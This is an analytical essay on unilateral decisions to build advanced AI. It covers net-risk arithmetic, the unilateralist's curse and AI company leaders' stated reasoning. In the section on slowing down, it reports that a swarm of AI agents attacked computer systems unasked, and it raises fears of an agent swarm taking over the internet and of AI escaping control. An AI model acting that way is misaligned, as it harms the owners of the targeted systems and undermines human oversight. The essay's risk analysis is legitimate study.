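# Unilateral decisions to trade AI risk against other risks on humanity's behalf

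## The decision and the parties able to make it

A single company or government can now make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that may affect whether humanity survives. A developer may think that a very powerful AI system would be dangerous and still conclude that building it would leave humanity safer, because the system could help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters. If the developer builds the system, it accepts a risk of death on behalf of billions of people who took no part in the decision. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures took the risk of extinction from AI seriously enough to sign a statement that placed it alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

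### What counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that extinction alone would be too narrow a definition. For example, a nuclear war could leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime could use new technology to control the whole world permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

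The choice of definition can change what a developer counts as a risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, takes "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so machines that outlived us might count as humanity's continuation. Some people find that prospect attractive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed views of AI risk, records four speakers who argue that AI will carry life from Earth to other places. Someone with that outlook could decide that a future with thriving machines and no people is not a risk, although it would be one under any definition that treats killing all humans as enough for a catastrophe.

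Bostrom's definition also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never attains anything close to the technology it could have had. Giving up advanced AI forever might therefore meet the definition. This is a serious argument against a permanent ban but a very weak one against a ten-year delay.

### The arithmetic of the net-risk claim

The net-risk claim is that building advanced AI lowers the total probability of catastrophe, counting both the risk it adds and the risks it removes. *Why They Disagree* found an outline of this claim in the reasoning of five speakers: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change threaten humanity, and superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could neutralise these threats. This reasoning covers only the benefits of building AI. A developer needs three numbers to make the claim properly.

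Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe that building adds, *r* the risk from all other sources, and *k* the share of *r* that AI would remove. If nobody builds, the total risk is *r*. If somebody builds, there are two ways to fail. AI causes a catastrophe, with probability *a*; or humanity gets past that danger, with probability 1 − *a*, and then succumbs to what remains of the others, with probability (1 − *k*)*r*. The total is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)*r*. This is lower than *r* only if

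*a* < *kr* / (1 − (1 − *k*)*r*)

Suppose that *r* is 5% and *k* is 50%. The limit is then 0.025 divided by 0.975, or about 2.6%. (It lies slightly above 2.5% because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once: in a few of the cases where AI destroys humanity, one of the remaining dangers would have done so anyway.)

Five developers might agree about *r* and *k* but disagree about *a*, putting it at 1%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 25%. All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. Each developer is honest and wants what is best for humanity. Four of them calculate that building would raise the total risk, so they hold back. The developer at 1% calculates that building would lower the total from 5% to about 3.5%, so it builds, exposing everyone to the risk, including the other four. The developer at 8% estimates that this raises the total to 10.3%, and the developer at 25%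 estimates that it raises the total to about 27%.

The limit moves a good deal with the other two numbers, which are also guesses:

| Risk from other sources (*r*) | Share AI removes (*k*) | Limit on *a* | Developers who would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | none |
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% | the one at 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | those at 1% and 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 11.1% | those at 1%, 4% and 8% |
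| 30% | 50% | 17.6% | all but the one at 25% |

Even if AI would eliminate every other danger, *a* can be no higher than *r*. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than everything else combined therefore can't defend the net-risk claim, however useful the technology. But a developer that considers AI fairly dangerous can still pass the test if it thinks the other risks are greater.

A government that fears defeat by a rival may estimate the danger to itself at 30% and then treat that figure as the danger to humanity. Most of the outcomes it fears would not be existential catastrophes, but the one it risks by building AI would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials who see the choice as "risk omnicide or lose" might take the gamble.

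The inequality also compares building only with never building, but a developer can usually build later instead. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) examines this option using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. The first superintelligence would be a step risk, a one-time danger after which a well-behaved system could remove most others. Delay adds to the state risks but gives researchers time to reduce the step risk. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would lower the AI risk by about one percentage point, while all natural dangers together add roughly 0.0001 of a point a year. On these figures, waiting reduces the total risk unless human-made dangers add more than about one point a year. These were one author's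 rough figures in 2022, when he put the risk from a superintelligence built immediately at 50%, but the same comparison can be made with other figures.

Timing matters even for the most optimistic of the five developers, which estimates *a* at 1%. If its 5% of other risk is spread evenly over a century, and five more years of safety work would halve its estimate of *a*, then total risk is 3.5% if it builds today and about 3.1% if it builds in five years. This developer can therefore be right that AI lowers total risk but still be wrong to build it now.

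Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) has since introduced a much higher limit. He argues that there is no safe baseline to compare AI with, because some 170,000 people die every day and other technologies will bring their own dangers. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, so launching it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate universal death is below 97%.

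The 97% and 2.6% figures are answers to different questions. Bostrom's model counts the expected years of life of people now alive, and most of the deaths AI would prevent are from old age. Those deaths are not existential catastrophes, so *r* does not include them. For the developer at 25%, building AI would, by its own figures, raise life expectancy to over a thousand years and also multiply the total risk of catastrophe by five. One can consistently accept Bostrom's calculation and reject the net-risk claim, so a developer that cites the calculation has not shown that the claim is true.

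### Who can act alone

A unilateral decision is one that a party can carry out without the agreement of the others it affects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical case in which twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour and cools the planet.

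In AI the obvious counterparts are frontier developers: companies or state programmes able to build the most capable AI systems of their time. Lawmakers have wanted a definition based on something easier to measure. California's Senate Bill 53 covers general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law's frontier developers are those that "trained or initiated the training" of such models. The threshold is a rough guide to which developers are at or near the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counted the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as near the frontier in late 2025, although its training took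 only about a twenty-fifth of that amount of computation.

These companies face some legal checks. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These controls are mild; an analysis for the California State Assembly called the state's bill "very light-touch". The federal government may go further. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted it to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and by December three serious bills included that power. The strictest would require approval before any release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

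Such a veto gives the company's government a say in the decision, but people in other countries still have none, although a catastrophe would reach them too. Bostrom and colleagues made the general point that where no international law applies, deferring to national law recreates the same problem among nations, and the nation keenest on a project is the most likely to permit it.

The United States and China currently matter most. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a worldwide halt, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, they thought the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Rendall and colleagues, however, find little sign that China is yet racing to superintelligence. They cite a 2020 survey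 that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with general human-level skills, but frontier work takes thousands of specialised chips, so there are few real contenders for now.

The number of parties able to make this decision may not stay small, because AI progress depends on methods as well as chips. Better methods let a developer get more out of the same hardware, and a researcher without a data centre can publish a method or release a trained model for anyone to copy. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict certain research as well as large training runs. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

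Bostrom and colleagues describe a precedent from physics for the lone researcher. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He reconsidered when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic programme. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat had weighed the danger of sharing his idea against the danger of a German bomb, but he had already shared it by the time he revised both estimates.

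### Who bears the result

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build human-level AI, shows that the usual case for caution no longer holds when the cost of one player's failure falls on all of them at once. Standard investment theory holds that the value of waiting rises with the cost of a mistake, and a company that stays out of an ordinary race does avoid the loss if the winner's product fails. If it stays out of the AI race, it gives up the prize and still faces much of the danger.

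The parties able to make this decision are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that his prospects of reaching 65 depend more on Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, than on almost anyone else.

The gains and losses would not fall evenly. Bostrom argues in a 2026 paper that an early launch is better for the old and the sick, who may not live to see a later one, while the young and healthy have more time to wait for safer systems. He adds that people who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profit and glory.

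### Three separate questions

When the developer at 1% goes ahead, a critic can object in three quite different ways.

The critic can dispute the estimate. Perhaps *a* is 8%, or AI would remove a tenth of the other dangers rather than half. These are hard factual questions that better evidence would help answer.

The critic can also object to how the decision was made without disputing that estimate. Five developers considered the decision, and the one with the lowest estimate of the danger made it for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting tendency to act too often the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even among well-meaning parties whose individual estimates are unbiased.

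The critic can also ask what authority the developer had. Suppose that 1% is exactly right and that all five developers come to agree on it. The objection to how they decide no longer applies, and building does lower the total risk, but five developers have still chosen for eight billion people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a smaller version, in which two of the three parties able to act are in favour and almost all of the millions affected are against. They suggest that it might seem morally preferable to ask the millions. Bostrom's comparison with surgery raises the same problem. A surgeon can be right about the odds of an operation, but the decision still belongs to the patient. With AI there are billions of patients, and a correct value of *a* does not determine whose choice should prevail, because even if they all accepted the same three numbers, a healthy twenty-year-old and a dying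 man of eighty would have good reasons to choose differently.

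## What AI company leaders have claimed

The heads of the leading AI companies accept that AI could kill everyone. In May 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which concerns human extinction. Elon Musk had signed an open letter that March asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he launched the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI). All four have since built more powerful systems.

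They have given several explanations for this, which bear on different parts of the arithmetic. Some are promises of benefits such as cures, which do not affect the probability of catastrophe. Others are promises of help against pandemics, climate change or war, which are claims about *r* and *k*. A third kind is that a particular company makes AI less dangerous by taking part, which is a claim about *a*. Only the promises of help against other catastrophes involve trading one danger for another, and they are vague.

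### Cures and abundance

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has personal reasons for impatience, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a TIME interview by Perrigo (2025), Hassabis expressed a similar hope that in ten years or more, AI might cure "maybe all diseases" and help to develop fusion power or better batteries. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he called the deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been suppressed "a form of murder".

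These are serious reasons to want the technology, but they don't change *r*. Even when judged by lives saved, Andreessen's point depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Each extra percentage point of risk that AI kills all eight billion of us adds 80 million expected deaths. Even on the very generous assumption that AI would end death from every cause on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In 2022, McAleese roughly guessed that a year of safety research would lower it by one point.

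### Help against other catastrophes

Hassabis came closest to a net-risk claim in the TIME interview. He told Perrigo that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "It's almost like the cavalry," he said. His main example was climate change. He doubts that countries will act together quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, leaving new technology as the remaining option, some of it designed with AI's help. He also suggested that nearly free energy would end much of the scarcity he regards as a major source of conflict, and that his company had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity. Amodei (2026) makes a similar but briefer claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he recalls suggesting in an earlier essay that AI could contribute to global peace.

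Hassabis's claims don't supply the values the inequality needs. He said that AI would help with these problems, but not what share of the danger it would remove or how likely any of them was to end civilisation. Only a small part of what people fear from climate change would count towards *r*. He also acknowledged not knowing *a*. Because eminent scientists disagreed about whether AI systems would try to escape human control, he inferred that the field did not yet know enough "to actually quantify the risk", though he thought the risk significant. Someone who has none of these three numbers can hope that AI will lower the total risk but can't have calculated that it will.

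Hassabis's pessimism about cooperation also weakens his case for optimism about AI. He wants AI's help because he expects collective action on climate to come too late. But when Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, he named cooperation on AI between countries, companies and researchers, which he thought the world might need within five to ten years. If governments can't cooperate in time on climate, we should expect them to struggle with AI too, which raises *a*. He might answer, perhaps correctly, that AI is the easier case because it involves a handful of developers whereas almost everyone burns fuel, but he would need to argue for this.

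Pandemics present another difficulty, because AI may make them more likely. In a conversation with Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei listed bioterrorism among his worries about AI, and Hassabis had told TIME that systems built to find cures could also find toxins. The inequality treats the other dangers as a fixed amount from which AI subtracts. Suppose instead that *r* is 5%, with engineered pandemics accounting for 2 points and everything else for 3. AI halves the 3 points but also helps terrorists, which raises the 2 points to 3. The other dangers now come to 4.5%, so AI has removed only a tenth of them, and the limit on *a* is about 0.5%. If AI had left the pandemic risk alone, the limit would have been about 1.6%. (A developer can count the extra pandemics under *a* instead and get nearly the same answer, as long as it counts them somewhere.)

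### Making AI safer by taking part

Amodei justifies Anthropic mainly by its expected effect on AI risk, with little reference to other dangers. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he and his colleagues founded the company because they thought its existence could lower the overall risk from AI. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top", and it works largely through imitation. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason, and those companies become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure, and competitors can copy any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

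Other founders have given related reasons. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society. Musk argued when he launched xAI that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting.

An argument of this kind compares two values of *a*: the risk if Anthropic is in the field, and the risk if others build AI without it. It needs no estimate of the risk from nuclear war or pandemics, but it assumes that others would build AI anyway, and it needs some reason to think that the company's good example outweighs any harm it does by competing. Amodei acknowledges this harm, writing that a company can pull others upward more strongly if it leads them, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His evidence for the good example comes from recruiting thousands of candidates, and he believes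 that the company's record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. The acceleration is harder to assess because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

Yet Amodei argues in the September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. By that reasoning, if Anthropic has brought those levels closer, it has increased the risk. Suppose that an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by two percentage points and that competition from Anthropic has brought the critical date forward by six months. The company's example would then have to lower the risk by more than one point for its overall effect to be a reduction.

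Amodei adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that somebody builds carelessly or uses maliciously. This is plausible, but it can't count as a reduction in *r*, because those dangers exist only if somebody builds AI. The same is true of his warning that not building the technology may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which is an argument for building it before a worse rival does. A permanent dictatorship supported by AI would be an existential catastrophe, but AI would have made it possible.

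### The chances of disaster they have given

Two of the four, Amodei and Musk, have estimated the chance of disaster. In a podcast interview in 2023, Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and at a public event in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Musk said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10–20%, though he thought the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. In 2025, Hassabis called the chance "non-zero" and would not give a number. Altman described the worst case in January 2023 as "lights out for all of us".

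These remarks are loose, and things could go really badly without destroying humanity's prospects. If we nevertheless treat the percentages as values of *a*, we can work out how dangerous the rest of the world would have to be before building AI lowered the total:

| Chance of disaster from AI | *r* needed if AI removes every other danger | *r* needed if AI removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the low end for both men) | over 10% | over 18% |
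| 20% (Musk's high end) | over 20% | over 33% |
| 25% (Amodei in 2025) | over 25% | over 40% |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 25% and expects AI to halve the other dangers would therefore need to think that humanity has a 40% chance of ruining itself by other means. Amodei's case for Anthropic doesn't require such a gloomy view of a world without AI. He can consistently believe in a 25% risk and run the company if he thinks the risk would be 30% without Anthropic.

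The 2023 statement allows a similar check. Its signatories did not commit to an exact comparison, but suppose they thought AI, nuclear war and pandemics were equally likely to cause extinction, and ignored all other risks. Then *r* is about twice *a*, and AI would have to remove roughly half of the danger from nuclear war and pandemics to make up for the danger it adds.

By January 2026 Amodei was more guarded, writing that nothing in that month's essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He also wrote that if humanity acts decisively and carefully, "our odds are good", a line quoted by a reader in *dario amodei the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Good odds could mean a 75% chance of survival or a 99% chance, and whether the net-risk claim is at all likely to be true depends on which it is.

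### Whether building AI is a roll of the dice

Amodei thinks this way of talking can mislead. In the November essay, he objects to people who imagine that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Developers can train a system carefully or carelessly, learn to look inside it, and hold it back when something looks wrong. So the question is how to build AI as well as whether to, and he believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

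He is right that *a* is not fixed, since developers can lower it by taking care. Drivers can also reduce the chance of a crash by taking care, but it still makes sense to ask how often people crash, given how they actually drive. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to build needs to know the risk given what it and its competitors will probably do under the pressures they face. The risk under ideal conduct is lower, but a developer should use that figure only if it has good grounds to expect ideal conduct from everyone.

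At Davos, Hassabis called technical safety "a very tractable problem" if researchers have enough time and the best of them work together, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He added that they may not get the chance, because separate projects will be racing one another. If so, *a* depends heavily on whether competitors cooperate, which no single developer can decide.

The dice objection also reflects the builder's perspective. A nurse in Nairobi can't train a model more carefully or delay its release. Other people's choices determine her chances, so for her the risk is not very different from a roll of the dice.

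### Who would decide to stop

Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and in the same essay he promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a remarkable promise from the head of a frontier developer, but its condition is extremely hard to meet. Someone who thought that AI had a 60% chance of killing everyone could still believe that building it safely was possible, so the promise would certainly not take effect at 25%.

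The "we" presumably means Anthropic's leaders. They founded the company on the opposite belief and would lose a great deal by giving it up, so they are poorly placed to notice that it has become false. Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, would have access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models. They might well produce the evidence for stopping, but on this description the company would still decide whether to stop. Amodei also writes that a slower pace would give people time to deliberate, and that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which is much less than a say in whether anyone builds it.

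Some critics think Anthropic's standard of evidence has slipped. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes one of them, Harlan Stewart, who contrasts two passages. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Stewart's comparison is a little unfair, since the later passage is mainly about when governments should impose stricter rules and the earlier one is about how Anthropic should behave. Even so, the two standards are hard to reconcile, because the first requires evidence of safety before the company can relax, while the second requires evidence of danger before the public can intervene.

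### The turn towards slowing down

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might help society get things right but would need coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer more time. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. In an essay that month, quoted by thezvi, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". A commenter in *dario amodei the adolescence of technology* replied that the difficulty of arranging a slowdown seemed about as hard to predict as the difficulty of controlling AI. It's a good point, because Amodei, who had criticised others for being too sure of disaster, was himself very sure that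 a slowdown would fail.

By September Amodei wanted one, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Both reasons are about *a*. He had not decided that war or pandemics were less of a threat, and he still expected the cures.

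Amodei had also come to think that time was worth more than before. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models then were too weak for studying the dangers that matter now, and that it would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This usefully corrects McAleese's comparison, which gives every year of waiting the same value. If Amodei is right, a year of safety research accomplishes more when researchers have systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so the best time to wait is late in AI development.

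The other leaders backed Amodei within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) adds that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. The leaders were under some pressure, as an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected the companies of seeking favourable regulation and dared them to slow down without waiting for the government.

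None of this amounted to a decision to stop. In November Amodei still called a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also thinks democracies should slow down by no more than the lead American companies have over Chinese ones, because he fears China would otherwise pull ahead. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months in 2025. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but if the lead is still about that long, American companies acting alone could gain only a quarter to a half of that time. Gaining the rest would require China's cooperation or a longer lead, so his plan calls for both talks with China and continued controls on chip exports.

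## Why the most favourable estimate decides

When any one developer can build AI on its own judgement, the most optimistic developer can go ahead despite the others' doubts, so their estimates of the danger don't average out. This effect is called the unilateralist's curse, and a simple mathematical model by Bostrom and colleagues shows how quickly it grows with the number of parties.

### The model

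Each of *N* parties cares only about the common good and can undertake the same initiative alone. The initiative has a true value, *V*\*, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows *V*\*, so each party forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error that is independent of the other parties' errors. A party acts if its estimate is above zero. The initiative goes ahead if at least one party acts, and its effect is the same whichever party that is.

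Suppose that the initiative is harmful, so *V*\* is below zero. A party will hold back unless its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which means an error greater than −*V*\*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no greater than *x* (the cumulative distribution of the errors). One party then holds back with probability *F*(−*V*\*). All *N* parties hold back with that probability multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance that at least one of them acts is

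1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

As *N* grows, this chance rises towards certainty, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. The one exception they give is when errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it, so no party ever makes a bad enough mistake.

For their examples, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. If *V*\* is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so a single party would mistakenly act about 16% of the time. The table shows what happens with more parties, and what would happen if the initiative were equally beneficial instead (*V*\* = +1).

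| Parties able to act | Average error of the highest estimate | Chance that someone acts if *V*\* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if *V*\* = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | almost 100% |

The individuals in this table are unbiased, each as likely to estimate too low as too high. But the highest of several estimates is usually too high, and the average error grows with the size of the group. The figures in the second column come from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces them. Smith and Winkler studied one decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate, but the arithmetic is the same. If an initiative is worth −1, the highest estimate of its value is on average +0.16 with five parties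 and +0.54 with ten.

The curse is worst on subjects people know least about, because the result depends on how large the errors are compared with the harm. If the five parties' errors were half as large, the chance that one of them would undertake the harmful initiative would fall from 58% to 11%. If the errors were twice as large, the chance would rise to 84%.

### Overpaying at auctions

Economists knew a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to catastrophes. In 1971, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. When several companies bid for the same tract, each relies on its own geologists' estimate of the oil. These estimates may be right on average, but the winner tends to be the company whose geologists were too optimistic. The auctions a company won "were not a random sample" of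 those it entered (Fortune, 2025). The engineers called this the winner's curse.

The gap between the highest bid and the next can be wide. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that in a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids for the same land totalled $370 million. This doesn't prove that the winners overpaid.

Thaler also describes an experiment in which the true value was known. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins or other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. A group that is too pessimistic on average can therefore still suffer the curse, because the outcome depends on its most optimistic member. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about the unilateralist's curse. Even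 if most parties lean towards pessimism, the chance of a mistaken action still grows with their number, as long as a sufficiently large error is possible.

Larger groups did worse in the laboratory too. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction. Experience didn't reliably help. In a similar experiment, construction managers, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better than students.

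In the winner's curse, a company that bids too much for an oil field loses its own money and its rivals escape the loss, whereas in the unilateralist's curse, a party that wrongly undertakes a harmful initiative harms everyone, including those who judged it correctly. The oil company can also learn from disappointing results and bid less next time, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in that way.

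### Why a jury does better

Adding more honest judges makes a decision worse when any one of them can act alone, although people usually expect more judges to improve a decision. The best-known reason for that expectation is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a jury is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of the jury is more likely to be right than a single member. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

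Both results are correct, and they can apply to the same people. Each of the five parties considering an initiative worth −1 has an 84% chance of seeing that it is harmful. A majority would wrongly approve it only 3% of the time, and the average of their estimates would be above zero only about 1% of the time. But if any one of them can act alone, the initiative goes ahead 58% of the time. The group has the same information in each case, and only the decision rule differs. As the number of people who can act alone grows, it becomes almost certain both that a majority would reject the harmful initiative and that somebody will undertake it.

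### The five developers

Of the five developers introduced earlier, only one gave an estimate below 2.6%, the point at which building stops lowering the total risk. That developer's estimate was 1%, and the average of all five is 10%. If the average is correct, building raises the total risk from 5% to about 12%, but the developer who estimated 1% builds anyway.

The other four estimates have no effect on this result. If those developers doubled their estimates, or lowered them all to 3%, exactly one developer would still build. Only a change in the lowest estimate could prevent building. If the developer at 1% moved to 3%, nobody would build. A sixth developer could not make building less likely, however worried it was, but it could make building more likely if it were optimistic.

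Rendall and colleagues expect that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and they warn that the least cautious one may determine the outcome. They also worry about developers with bad intentions, though the problem arises in the model even without them.

Estimates of risk don't really follow a bell curve, if only because they can't be negative, but the argument doesn't depend on that shape. It requires only that each developer has some chance of mistakenly concluding that building is worthwhile. If that chance is 10% and the developers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

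The assumption of independence is more doubtful. AI developers read the same research and recruit from the same small group of people, so their estimates are likely to share some error. Smith and Winkler give a simple example with two estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the estimates are independent, at least one is too high 75% of the time, but if they always err in the same direction, this falls to 50%. Shared error therefore makes five developers behave more like two or three independent ones. That weakens the curse but doesn't remove the danger, because if the shared error is optimistic, all five will want to build.

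### Rabbits and hydrogen bombs

Bostrom and colleagues use the story of Thomas Austin to illustrate the harm that one person can do. Austin, a landowner, released rabbits on his Australian estate in 1859 to hunt, and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants overran much of the continent.

Genetic evidence supports the old belief that Austin was responsible for Australia's rabbit invasion. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compares DNA from 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. It finds that 57 of the 62 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres, and traces that group to the 24 rabbits Austin received from England. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year.

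The same study suggests that Austin's decision was less foolish than it looks. Settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, and for seventy years the animals had either died out or failed to spread. But those rabbits were mostly domestic, whereas Austin's had wild ancestry and were probably better suited to the country, so the reassuring record was a poor guide to what his would do. AI developers could make a similar mistake by inferring from the safety of today's systems that much more capable ones will be safe.

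The story is an incomplete example of the curse, though. It shows that one person's action can be enough, but Bostrom and colleagues don't identify anyone who considered releasing rabbits and decided against it. Austin's neighbours might well have agreed with him, in which case they shared his error.

Their example of the hydrogen bomb fits the model better. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon, but thought ending the secrecy was worth the risk. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publication was a mistake. Either way, the four governments' restraint could not keep the secret once a magazine outside the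 original group decided to publish. A frontier developer that counts only its present rivals may likewise underestimate how many people will be able to make the decision.

### When the initiative is good

The model doesn't show that building AI is a bad idea. It predicts how people will behave for a given value of *V*\*, but it can't be used to find *V*\*. The developer at 1% may be right, and the other four may have overestimated the danger. If so, it is fortunate that the developer didn't need their permission. The last column of the table shows this advantage. When an initiative would do good, a single party misses the opportunity 16% of the time, but a group of five almost never does, because all five would have to be too cautious.

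The curse does damage only when *V*\* is negative, and optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about whether it is. An optimist can therefore object that the curse is a problem for people with bad projects, and that this project is a good one.

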